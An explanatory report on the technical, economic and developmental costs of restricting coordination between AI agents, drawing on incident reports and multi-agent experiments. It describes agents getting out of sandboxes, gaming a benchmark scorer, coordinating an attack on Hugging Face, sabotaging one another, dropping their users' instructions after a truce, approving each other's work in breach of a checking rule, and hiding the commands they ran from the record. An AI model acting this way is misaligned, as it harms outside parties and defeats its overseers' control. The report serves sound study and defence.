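# The costs of restricting coordination between AI agents: technical difficulty, economic loss and slower development

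## What it would mean to restrict coordination between AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools in a loop. It plans a step, carries it out, observes the result and repeats this until it finishes the task or somebody stops it. Firms increasingly run agents in groups. One agent may split a programming job into parts and hand them to others, or one company's agent may deal with another's.

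A restriction on coordination is a rule that limits how agents adjust their actions to one another. A government could impose it by law, an AI laboratory could adopt it as a safety policy, or the operator of an online marketplace could write it into the terms of use. Limits on agents became a public issue in 2026, after OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that their models had hacked outside organisations, according to Global News. A restriction would prevent some harms, but it would also require engineering work, reduce economic output and slow development. The size of these effects depends above all on what the rule forbids.

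### Agents, links and isolation

The loop separates an agent from a chatbot that answers one question and stops. An everyday example of an agent is a coding assistant that edits a file, runs the tests, reads the error message and edits again. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, does not count a system without this loop as an agent.

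A multi-agent system exists when two or more agents can affect what each other does or knows. Reid and colleagues call any channel for this a "link", which includes plain-English messages and folders that both agents can read and write. Two employees' scheduling assistants that write to the same office calendar therefore form a multi-agent system, even if they never message each other.

Coordination means that agents adjust their actions to one another. For example, an assistant might see on a shared calendar that another assistant has booked the meeting room for ten o'clock, and book it for eleven instead. This is tacit coordination, which agents achieve without messages, by observing one another's actions or by reasoning alike. Copies of the same model are likely to coordinate this way because they tend to respond to the same situation in the same way.

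Collusion is coordination that serves the agents or their owners at the expense of a third party, or against the rules set for the agents. If the pricing agents of two petrol stations on the same road both learn to keep prices up, drivers pay more. Collusion can also harm the agents' own operator. Rzeczpospolita's *Boty wchodzą ze sobą w zmowę* describes a study in which paired agents approved each other's work in breach of a checking rule, sometimes without any stated agreement.

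Isolation means running agents so that no information can pass between them. For example, an insurer that wants two independent opinions on a claim can give the file to two agents on separate machines with no shared storage. A sandbox is a closed computing environment that limits what an agent can reach, and an air gap is the absence of any connection between a system and outside networks. Neither necessarily isolates agents from each other, because agents in the same sandbox may be free to exchange messages even if it is air-gapped.

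Many agents can run at once without coordinating. A laboratory can give the same mathematical problem to a hundred agents, let each work alone and have an ordinary program keep the best answer. No agent's behaviour depends on another's, so even a total ban on contact between agents would not affect this arrangement. If the laboratory instead has another agent read the hundred answers and write a combined one, that agent's output depends on theirs, which creates a link between them. Agents may also depart from the planned arrangement. In a July 2026 security test, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, according to an investigation cited in Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*.

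### Three settings in which agents meet

Who could enforce a restriction on coordination between two agents depends on who governs each of them. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three settings by the minimum common governance that binds any two interacting agents.

Some agents all belong to one owner, such as a company's help-desk agents that sort IT tickets, pass them to the right team and reset passwords. The company sets every agent's permissions and controls the network they run on, so it can cut any link on its own.

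When several firms send agents into a shared marketplace or platform, each firm governs its own agents, but all of them accept a participation agreement and use the same infrastructure. A restriction on coordination would be part of that agreement. The operator could monitor traffic on the platform and enforce the restriction there, but no participant can fully observe the agents it deals with, or control them.

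**Agents on the open internet.** A private person's assistant contacts agents it has not dealt with before, and no central authority governs both sides. Reid and colleagues treat distrust as the default here. A law could still bind the agents' owners if they can be identified.

The settings currently differ a good deal in how much their agents coordinate. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups in mid-2026 and found that few organisations deliberately connect their agents. Coding was the main exception, because commercial coding tools already start worker agents to handle parts of a job in parallel. Some customer-facing systems also chain agents. A router agent might pass a query to a specialist, typically in a single hand-off without back-and-forth, and often only one agent is active at a time. These findings cover a selection of firms at one point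 in time, and the field moves quickly. If they are roughly right, a strict ban imposed now would disrupt software development first, and much of its cost elsewhere would fall on systems that firms have not yet built.

An owner can choose where to deploy its own agents without being able to control which other agents contact them. Consumer agents such as OpenClaw, which private users run for open-ended errands, have begun to appear as "users" of companies' customer services. If a rule prohibited contact with outside agents, a retailer would have to determine whether it was dealing with a customer or a customer's agent.

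### Restrictions from strictest to mildest

The table lists five restrictions, ordered by how much contact between agents each would still allow. A regulator could combine them or apply them only to certain models.

| Restriction | What it stops | What stays allowed |
|---|---|---|
| No contact between agents | Every message, shared file or other link between agents | Single agents with tools; many agents in parallel, if a person or an ordinary program collects the results |
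| Air-gapped operation | Every connection to outside networks | Teams of agents inside the sealed environment, working on data that staff bring in |
| Contact only within one owner's systems | Dealings with other owners' agents | An orchestrator (an agent or program that assigns work and checks results) and its workers; hand-offs between departments |
| Contact only through a monitored channel | Private messages and improvised side channels | Contact with any agent on any subject, as long as the overseer can read it |
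| A ban on one subject, such as prices | Exchanges between agents on that subject | All other cooperation; each owner's agent still sets its own prices |

The order is approximate, because an air gap and a ban on contact restrict different things. A lone research agent loses the web under an air gap, but a ban on contact barely affects it. A team of coding agents that works on local files may tolerate an air gap, but a ban on contact breaks up the team. Any web page that two agents can both edit is also a link in Reid and colleagues' sense, so a strict ban on contact would have to limit what agents may write online as well as whom they may message.

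A rule that let agents communicate only with other agents of the same owner would favour large firms, whose purchasing, accounts and logistics agents could keep working together. A small firm that buys these services from outside would lose the equivalent links. The rule would also have to define "owner", since many organisations now rent agents from a supplier, which may run them on its own platform or tailor them inside the customer's systems.

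Researchers at Google DeepMind conclude that agents deprived of legitimate channels will set up unmonitored ones, and that designers should offer channels that are attractive to use and easy to audit. In their experiment, reported in The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?*, 100 agents worked on a list of mathematical conjectures and had a message board, a shared knowledge base and direct messages. Within an hour some of them had found a way to cheat the test, and the trick spread through the knowledge base and the messages. Other agents then used the same channels to audit the false proofs, warn their peers and file complaints. This is good evidence that agents can use the same channel to spread cheating and to warn about it. But the agents had channels from the start, so the experiment doesn't show whether agents without any would set up their own.

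A ban on coordination about one subject is the narrowest restriction and still allows most useful cooperation, but it is weak against tacit coordination. For example, under a ban on messages about prices, two pricing agents can still coordinate by watching each other's public price lists.

### What people have asked for

As of mid-October 2026, no government, laboratory or campaign appears to have proposed an outright ban on coordination between AI agents, although a bill or policy paper that the press did not cover may contain one. The demands that made the news have other targets, but several would limit coordination as a side effect.

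The most prominent is an open letter of 13 October 2026, whose signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* reported 463 signatories from 34 countries, and InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026) reported 499 on 19 October. The signatories want organisations that develop, deploy or test "cyber-capable" models, those able to find and exploit software flaws, to adopt strong containment at once and to "initially default to air gapping". They also want an international body to standardise safe ways of giving such models more access, including internet access, and to record containment failures. Companies would have to report those failures, and the reports would eventually become public.

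As quoted by dpa-AFX, the recommendation covers only cyber-capable models, in both testing and deployment. It sets no threshold for "cyber-capable", so which models it covers in practice depends on who sets one. Some press accounts described a different scope. CNA, carrying a Reuters report, made it sound broader by writing of air-gapping "frontier AI models", while NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI* made it sound narrower by describing, at one point, a cut-off during testing.

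The letter's demand is narrower than a ban on coordination. It covers only one class of model, and agents behind the air gap could still work together. The gap is also a starting point that better containment should replace. InfoCom reports that, for models that stay connected, the signatories want developers to weigh the range of actions they permit against their limited ability to predict what the model will do.

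Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter. He had offered a rival diagnosis of the incidents almost two weeks before it appeared. In a Fortune interview that Constantin (2026) summarises in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, LeCun said that the agents did exactly what people had asked of them and that "the sandboxes were leaky and horribly designed". He called the incidents "totally preventable" and said that many AI laboratories lack a basic grasp of cybersecurity.

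The two sides are closer than their tone suggests. The letter, as quoted in *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*, refers to "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". They disagree about whether competent engineering would have been enough. Infosecurity Magazine's *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority* distinguishes between the cases. Anthropic's models got out through a misconfigured test environment and then used ordinary weaknesses such as poor passwords, which fits LeCun's account well. OpenAI's model reportedly found and exploited a previously unknown vulnerability, and it appears to have recognised the boundary and treated it as an obstacle. That is harder to blame on a badly built sandbox alone. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, look for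 a middle ground between the cybersecurity community and the AI safety community, which has largely seen the incidents as a crisis of alignment (getting models to pursue what their developers intend).

Another group of proposals would tie safeguards to what an agent can do. Gleb Tsipursky, a consultant who helps organisations adopt AI, argues in Common Dreams that an assistant that summarises memos should face light rules, and an agent that can log in to live systems, run code, spend money or contact outside systems on its own should face heavy ones. The heavy rules would require isolated environments, limited credentials, human approval for high-impact actions, logging and a reliable way to shut the agent down. He argues mainly that regulators can check whether a system can reach a protected database, while developers could dispute for years whether it has reached "human-level" intelligence.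 Infosecurity Magazine's article takes a similar position based on the long-standing security principle of least privilege, under which a user or program gets only the access it needs.

Under such a scheme, contact with other agents would be one power among several, and most agents could keep it in some form. But powers add up across a group. If one agent may read payroll records and another may send e-mail outside the firm, each has moderate powers on its own, but with a link between them they can leak the payroll. Reid and colleagues argue more generally that failures in multi-agent systems cannot be reduced to failures of individual agents, so rules have to address the system as a whole. Tsipursky partly does this by asking evaluators to test whether agents coordinate with one another.

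Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, has made the strictest demand so far. In *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market*, Marcus (2026) compares today's agents to cars with defective brakes and calls for a temporary recall until companies can fix them. Removing these agents would end most contact between agents on the open internet, but teams of narrow or offline agents could continue.

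Other campaigns are less directly related to coordination between agents. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* reports that experts and public figures called in October 2025 for a ban on developing superintelligent AI until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe. A month earlier, the "red lines" appeal named uses such as launching nuclear weapons and behaviours such as self-replication, according to *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It's Too Late* (Jackson, 2025). In July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies signed a letter about the automation of AI development (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The European Commission has banned agents from some online meetings. TechRepublic's *'No AI Agents are Allowed.' EU Bans Use of AI Assistants* reports that the Commission put "No AI Agents are allowed" on a slide about online meetings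 in April 2025. That rule keeps note-taking software out of certain calls and does not affect how agents deal with each other elsewhere.

Part of the industry has considered loosening restrictions instead. Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reports that laboratories and security firms are debating whether to connect their test sandboxes to the internet. This would reverse a generation of practice, but they want to learn what the models can do in real conditions.

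### Three kinds of cost

Any restriction, weak or strong, brings technical difficulty, economic loss and slower development. The technical difficulty is in building, maintaining and staffing the sandboxes, filters and monitoring that keep agents separate. The economic loss is the output that firms and their customers miss out on when agents cannot divide a task or deal with another firm's agents. Slower development means that products, research results and new models arrive later.

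Each of these costs is the difference between what happens with the rule and what happens without it. Suppose an orchestrator and five workers finish a software job in two hours, and a single agent needs six. If a ban on contact between agents leads the firm to use a single agent, the delay is four hours. If the firm instead runs five isolated agents in parallel and pays an engineer to join the pieces, and this takes three hours in all, the delay is one hour and the engineer's wages become part of the cost. An estimate that ignores such workarounds will be too high.

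An estimate must describe what would happen without the rule just as carefully. A firm that would have built secure sandboxes anyway cannot count them as a cost of the rule, and one whose agents never exchange anything loses no output today, although it may lose options later. Work can also be interrupted without the rule, since a serious incident can stop it for weeks. The three costs overlap as well. A month that engineers spend on isolation adds their wages to the technical cost and may also delay the product by a month, so adding up separate estimates can count part of the same loss twice.

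## The harms a restriction is meant to prevent

A ban on contact between agents can prevent only the harms that contact makes possible. It would not stop a thousand copies of one model from making the same mistake on separate machines. Some failures come from too little coordination, and a ban would make those more likely. The benefit of a ban therefore depends on which failures are common and on what the agents would do if kept apart.

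### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) sorts the failures of multi-agent systems by whether people want the agents to cooperate and whether the agents have the same goals.

Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but fail to act together, as when two warehouse robots block each other in an aisle. Conflict happens when agents with different but overlapping goals fail to cooperate. Hammond and colleagues define it as any outcome off the Pareto frontier, meaning that at least one agent could do better without any other doing worse. By this definition, two companies' agents that overload a shared web service until it crashes are in conflict, even if neither is hostile, because both would have done better by holding back. They define collusion as any cooperation that people do not want.

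A ban on contact between agents is meant to prevent collusion. The standard example is collusion in markets, but Hammond and colleagues also worry about safety methods in which one AI system checks another, which fail if the two cooperate. The paired agents that broke the rules by approving each other's work are a small example of this.

Communication usually resolves miscoordination. If agents have the same goal and can talk, one can announce its plan and the rest can follow, because none has a reason to lie. Hammond and colleagues expect trouble mainly where talking is too slow or takes too many resources. They tested one such case, in which two GPT-3.5 models had to make way for an emergency vehicle. One was trained on the American rule of pulling over to the right, and the other on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations,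 compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. GPT-3.5 is long obsolete and the researchers built the clash into the training, so the failure rate is weak evidence about current agents. But better models could fail in the same way, because each convention works well until agents following different ones meet.

Hammond and colleagues also list seven conditions that make failures more likely. One agent may know something another doesn't, or may be unable to make a promise that others have reason to believe. Small changes can spread through a network, agents that adapt to one another can fall into feedback loops, and a group can develop abilities or goals that no single agent has. Interactions between agents can also give attackers new ways to compromise them. Finally, training or the market may favour agents with bad traits such as deceptiveness.

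A ban on contact would improve some of these conditions and worsen others. It would cut the paths along which errors and attacks spread, but it would also leave agents knowing less about each other and unable to make agreements.

*The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of AI risks, now lists multi-agent risks under the same three headings. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) also draws on this scheme, but lists cascading failures and information leaks between agents separately. A ban on contact is well suited to preventing these two harms, because both require a link between agents. None of these lists can show whether contact does more harm than good. Hammond and colleagues say that they leave out almost all the benefits of multi-agent systems.

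### Pooled effort: the attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented case of agents working together towards a forbidden goal is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days on OpenAI's premises.

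OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must exploit a known vulnerability in a program to retrieve hidden data. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way, so many agents had an impossible task. Some of these agents looked for ways to cheat and, while doing so, found a channel they shared with other agents.

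More than 50 agents were using the channel within a few hours. By 13 July, five days after it opened, it held over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of its roughly 1,200 users had joined the attack.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to compute the flag for any task, so they had no need to steal answers and could have got a perfect score by submitting the computed flags. But they expected an automated scorer to read the record of their work and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way, a check that OpenAI did not run. They started several large projects to deceive or tamper with the scorer, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of one of these. METR infers that most of the attackers wanted clues about how the scorer worked. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined in the peak hour found that 97 were interested in the scorer, and classed this interest as the main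 motive for around 60.

The agents divided the work. One issued about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods, and others passed on parts of their assignments. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task because the result would help the other agents. Of 533 agents that had been on the channel for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. Many noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and a few raised ethical doubts, but this rarely stopped them.

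It is less clear how much the cooperation achieved. METR concludes that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with a very long run. Some experiments ended the run of the agent that performed them, so only other agents could use what it learned. But the agents had found no general way past the scorer by 13 July, and METR concedes that much of the coordination may have distracted them. They sometimes overwrote each other's work. One agent announced a risky step, gave the others about forty seconds to object and went ahead.

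OpenAI already had a ban on contact, in a sense, but it failed. Effective isolation would almost certainly have prevented an attack by 700 agents. It would probably not have prevented the cheating, because agents were already looking for cheats before they found each other. A lone agent might also have tried to attack Hugging Face. One agent found both the working login credentials and the first weakness, though it had taken on the search for credentials as an assignment from the group.

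Other measures would have helped without restricting contact between agents. If OpenAI had removed the impossible tasks, far fewer agents would have had a reason to cheat. OpenAI had also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests to GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model behind about 5% of the agents. METR thinks such filters would probably have stopped many steps of the attack, but a test of how dangerous a model can be has to run without them.

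The investigators are frank about the limits of their work:

- They looked almost entirely at 7 to 13 July. Earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems and the extent of the damage to Hugging Face were outside their scope.
- Their records cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the channel. About 7% of the transcripts contain small tests of a trick that made the record show a different command from the one that ran.
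- The transcripts were too long for people to read, so the investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents. These made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack, and the investigators cannot rule out that it misled them.
- OpenAI could remove non-public information. According to METR, it removed nothing else of importance except where the text says so. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits.

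The account is most reliable on the counts of agents and messages, which come from stored messages. Its claims about motives are less certain because an AI inferred them from what other AIs wrote while they worked.

Cotra has also given a personal assessment, which she does not present as METR's. In the cheating known from six months earlier, a single agent would typically edit a test or open an answer file to get a better score. Compared with that, she writes, the incident feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover that would begin inside an AI company. She thinks that within another six months the leading agents will probably be able to keep a hidden deployment of themselves running in such a company, and that newer models could then expand it. Her "halfway" is an impression of distance, not a probability of takeover. It also assumes very fast progress and a further jump in how ambitiously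 agents misbehave and how well they cooperate. She grants that the agents in July made little effort to hide from people. If she is roughly right, the main benefit of isolation is preventing a future disaster rather than a repeat of July.

People can also pool the agents' results themselves. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, describe a cyberattack that Anthropic reported in November 2025. A state-linked group broke the attack into tasks that each looked harmless and gave them to Claude, Anthropic's model, without the full context. A ban on contact between agents would not stop this, because the attackers can carry the results from one task to the next.

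### Conflict: three agents and one server

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports an experiment based on something the company had seen in real use. Anthropic gave three copies of the same Claude model a virtual machine (a simulated computer) each and told them to rewrite the same Python program, which ran on a fourth machine. Each copy had to use a different new programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model.

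Agents from every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they began to sabotage one another. They disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly found and killed the others' programs, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work.

Anthropic sorts the endings into four kinds: one agent wins by force, usually by locking the others out; all but one give up; all three agree to a truce; or the fight is still going on when time runs out. With Mythos 5, 98% of the episodes ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or were never settled. The Mythos models often locked the other agents out before making peace, so greater ability did not simply make agents more peaceful.

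The fight came from contradictory orders and from three agents having control of one machine. A ban on messages would have left both causes in place. It would also have removed the agents' means of ending the fight, because many truces came about through notes they left in the shared code, apologising, explaining their orders and asking for a human to step in. A stricter ban that covered shared files and servers would have prevented the fight by keeping at least two of the agents off the shared machine. An ordinary permission system can also do that by letting only one agent at a time change the program. Under either rule, somebody would still have to decide which language the owners want.

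The truces also let the agents settle among themselves a question that belonged to their users. In several episodes, the Mythos 5 agents held a tournament to see which language ran fastest, and the losers then dropped their users' instructions. In one of these episodes, the agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but favour Rust. Ending the sabotage was clearly better than continuing it, but a user whose agent conceded might well call the agreement collusion.

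All the agents in this experiment were copies of one company's model, and each had full access to the machine they shared. Agents from different companies may find it harder to settle conflicts, but they will seldom have that much power over each other's work.

### Shared errors

Attacks and errors can spread from agent to agent. Hammond and colleagues describe research by Gu and others in which one manipulated image could take over a network of up to a million agents. Each compromised agent passed the attack on in its routine exchanges. The number of steps grew with the logarithm of the network's size, so a network of a million agents would take only about twice as many steps as a network of a thousand. Unintended errors also build up. When Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, the share of factual questions it could answer correctly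 from the text fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. A ban on contact between agents would stop both kinds of spread, at least where agents pass material to each other directly rather than through people who copy it.

Contact with other agents also exposes an agent to lies. Anthropic gave agents a series of decisions, such as which of two routes to take, and let them learn about the options only from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and the agents chose worse when that rate was higher, although they could have identified the liar by comparing reports. Accuracy fell to 0.62 for the Sonnet models, while Mythos 5 stayed near 0.85. But without the scouts, the agents would have known nothing about the options, so cutting off contact would have done little to improve their choices.

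Agents can also make the same error without communicating, because copies of one model tend to act alike. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 30 agents started work on a computer game at the same time, and 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. The duplicate names were harmless, but it would be worse if thousands of copies overlooked the same flaw in a contract or bought the same shares. Hammond and colleagues expect this risk to grow as more agents run on a small number of underlying models.

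Banning contact between copies of a model does not make them less alike. It may even do harm, because an agent that spots a shared mistake can no longer warn the others. This effect may be small, since Anthropic saw similar project choices and failures even among agents that could talk to each other. Hammond and colleagues suggest using a greater variety of models, which addresses the cause, and updating them gradually.

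The "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 shows how quickly similar reactions can add up. The American stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, while trading programs far simpler than today's agents bought and sold in response to the same price movements. Later studies found that these programs worsened the crash but did not start it. They influenced each other through market prices, which every trader has to see, so a ban on messages between them would have had no effect. A temporary halt in trading helped end the fall.

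### Exhausted common resources

Many agents can use up a shared resource even when no one intends harm. Hammond and colleagues give the example of an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town and lets its user choose later. One such assistant is a nuisance, but if everybody has one, the restaurants fill up with bookings, most of which nobody will keep. Hammond and colleagues also cite a 2024 benchmark in which groups of language models shared a fishing lake, a pasture or the right to pollute. The best of the 15 models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases, though newer models may do better.

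Anthropic found an extreme case when it asked agents to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. The agents had no other means of coordinating, and they soon wrote small programs that requested a place in the queue 30 times a second. In one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,500 requests. Because these figures come from a single run, they show how bad the problem can get but not how often it occurs.

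Banning contact would not have prevented this, since the agents were already unable to talk. They affected each other through the queue, because each request took capacity from the rest. It made sense for each agent to ask more often to get ahead, but together they blocked the system. Agents that could talk might have agreed to take turns. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents settle on common rules, but adds that its success would depend on their instructions and on the model's tendency to cooperate. Its experiments included an iterated prisoner's dilemma, a repeated game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it. The agents could talk, but they still all betrayed each other at the same moment.

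A cap on the number of requests per agent would be simpler and need no agreement. It works where one operator runs the queue and can tell the agents apart. No single operator handles restaurant bookings for a whole town, so the assistants or their makers would need a common rule.

Competitors could use a forum for agents to fix prices. Closing the forum would not entirely remove that danger, because Anthropic's pricing agents matched each other's prices even without exchanging messages.

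### Harm without a single culprit

Nobody has a reliable count of how often any of these harms occurs outside the laboratory, and current reporting rules may not produce one. Fernández Ashman and colleagues found that the European Commission's draft guidelines for reporting serious incidents under the EU's AI Act treat an incident as a single event with one system at fault. Harm that builds up over many small steps, or arises between systems that each work as designed, would be hard to report under them. The researchers want the guidelines to name interaction between AI systems as a possible cause and to let outsiders and whistleblowers file reports.

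This is an opinion piece about a draft, written in January 2026 by people who had already lobbied the Commission for these changes. Still, the gap they describe matters for any restriction on coordination. A regulator would need to know whether the agents in an incident had been in contact, and whether contact caused the harm or could have helped had there been any. The regulator couldn't learn either of these things from a report that names only one faulty system.

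## The technical difficulty of keeping agents apart

The operator of a group of agents has to determine whether the agents could affect one another, much as a regulator would after an incident. Switching off a messaging tool is easy, but it is harder to deal with everything else that two agents can both reach. Agents can also coordinate in some ways without any contact.

### Counting pairs and counting shared resources

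A group of n agents contains n(n−1)/2 pairs. Thirty agents form 435 pairs, and the roughly 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face incident formed about 719,000. An engineer who spent one minute on each pair in that incident would need about 12,000 hours, or six years of full-time work. Doubling the number of agents would roughly quadruple that time.

Engineers therefore audit shared resources instead of pairs of agents. Two agents can pass information only through something that connects them, and the same few resources usually connect all of them. If 1,200 agents share twenty services, an audit of those twenty covers every pair. But the audit has to include every shared service, because a single overlooked one can connect all 719,400 pairs. The agents in the Hugging Face incident ran in separate sandboxes, as METR points out, and still found a way to communicate.

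### The steps of isolation and what they cost

An operator starts by listing what the agents share, then cuts each shared resource or gives every agent its own copy.

| What agents share | How to separate it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Block all traffic except to a short list of destinations | Tasks that need the web or another system stop until somebody approves an exception |
| Storage | Give each agent its own files and clear its memory between tasks | Extra copies, and agents that repeat work already done |
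| Tools and services | Run a separate copy for each agent, or remove the tool | Machines, licences and maintenance |
| Accounts | Issue each agent its own login with narrow permissions | Staff time to issue, renew and withdraw logins |
| People | Assign different staff to different agents, or limit what staff may pass on | Salaries and slower hand-overs |

Some resources are much easier to copy for each agent than others. If each of 1,200 agents needs its own 20-gigabyte copy of some software libraries, the copies take up 24 terabytes, which fits on a few ordinary disks. A live database is harder to copy, because somebody must keep every copy up to date without letting agents write to each other's copies.

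Of the resources that agents share, operators are least likely to duplicate the model itself. Servers that run a large model handle many requests at once, and giving each agent its own set would leave most of that hardware idle. Anthropic asks outside organisations that test its models for hacking ability to use a test environment that, by default, has no internet access and only one outside connection, to the service that runs the model (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). So even agents in a carefully sealed environment usually depend on shared machines.

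The best evidence on how hard it is to cut links between agents comes from AI laboratories that had to do it in a hurry. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* explains that the agents had no direct internet access but got out indirectly through shared services. OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls, one around the sandbox and one around the whole computing cluster. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes can still reach. The two layers are meant to keep agents contained if one fails, but engineers have to build and maintain the same boundary twice.

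Moving existing work behind such boundaries takes time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped its leading models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It restored a limited path for running code fairly quickly and then examined each workload. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for completed tasks) on its latest models intended for release. On 18 August, more than a month after the attack, a significant number of workloads for its Astra model still had to be moved. OpenAI writes of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no figure for the cost.

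Anthropic's effort started in April 2026, before the summer's incidents. Anthropic set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default, retired shared internal services and reduced the number of people and programs with permanent access to sensitive systems. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work. If the engineers spent an average of two months on the effort, which is a guess, the total would be 25 engineer-years. After the July incidents, Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

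Both companies combine the cost of keeping agents apart with the cost of keeping them off the internet and keeping human attackers out, so their totals overstate what isolation between agents costs a laboratory. The totals are also a poor guide to the cost for ordinary firms. A company with ten office agents has far fewer links to cut, but it can't reassign 150 engineers to the work.

After cutting the links, the operator has to test whether the agents are separate. Anthropic asks its outside testers to check the configuration before every evaluation. It also asks them to have the model under test look for weaknesses in its own sandbox, first by analysing the configuration and then by trying to get out. The escape attempt should run under close human supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. These checks add model runs and staff hours before the evaluation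 begins.

Anthropic also wants testers to confirm that each task can still be solved, because agents are more likely to cheat on an impossible task, as happened at OpenAI in July. Cutting an agent's links can make a task impossible. An agent that has lost access to a file it needs may look for another way to reach it, so somebody has to check, for every cut, that the remaining tools are enough for the task.

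When Anthropic reviewed transcripts of its recent internal evaluations, it found no case in which a model had broken through the sandbox to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find that models had exploited configuration mistakes, though none of these led to a compromise of systems outside the sandbox. This is one company's review of its own systems, but it suggests that much of the testing budget should go toward finding ordinary configuration mistakes.

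A successful test also loses its value as models improve. Ajeya Cotra of METR says in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* that focusing only on securing test environments is a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable within six months and, if they still have the same motives, will try their hardest to find holes. If training changed those motives, much less would depend on the sandbox. Without such training, the tests have to be repeated, and OpenAI is developing tools that use its own models to do this regularly.

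The last step is to monitor the agents. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring takes additional computing power equal to roughly 20% of what is used to run the monitored models, though the share varies substantially between workloads. Detectors first inspect the model's internal activity, then pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more computing power. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. After the most serious alerts, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that nothing is wrong, and are expected to pause the work if they can't. This requires people on call day and night, and a false alarm that they can't clear in time stops legitimate research.

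OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it made this judgement in hindsight and about its own system. The 20% also covers detecting deception, data theft and sabotage, so monitoring only for contact between agents might require less.

### The confinement problem

Computer scientists faced a version of this difficulty half a century ago. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how to run a program so that it cannot transmit information to any program except its caller. His example was a customer who gives confidential data to somebody else's software and wants to be sure that the software's owner does not receive it. Unlike wrong answers, a leak generally gives the customer no evidence of a fault.

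Under Lampson's rule of "total isolation", a confined program may not call any other program. This would solve the problem if the program also kept no memory from one call to the next, but Lampson rejects the rule as "quite impractical", since even ordinary requests to the operating system count as calls. The rule would restrict AI agents even more, because they work by calling tools. Many agents also keep notes between sessions, which the memory condition would forbid.

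His more practical rule lets a confined program call another program if the second one is trusted or also confined. Confinement then spreads from program to program until it reaches something the customer has to trust, such as the operating system. For a group of agents, the operator must therefore either confine each tool the agents use or trust it not to carry information between them.

Lampson sorts the possible leaks into three kinds: storage that one program can write and another can read, legitimate outputs such as a bill, and "covert channels", which nobody intended for communication. The operator has to list every channel and block each one, but Lampson doubts that there is any rigorous way to identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. Even if auditors confirm that every listed channel is closed, they cannot show that the list is complete.

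Blocking a covert channel may require the operating system to slow the confined program down, and Lampson warns that the overhead may be high. A customer who can accept some leakage can reduce this overhead by limiting how much information the channel can carry. Two years later, Steven Lipner published a comment on the problem. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, he concluded that storage and legitimate channels can be closed with little loss of efficiency, while closing covert ones brings a "direct and unreasonable performance penalty".

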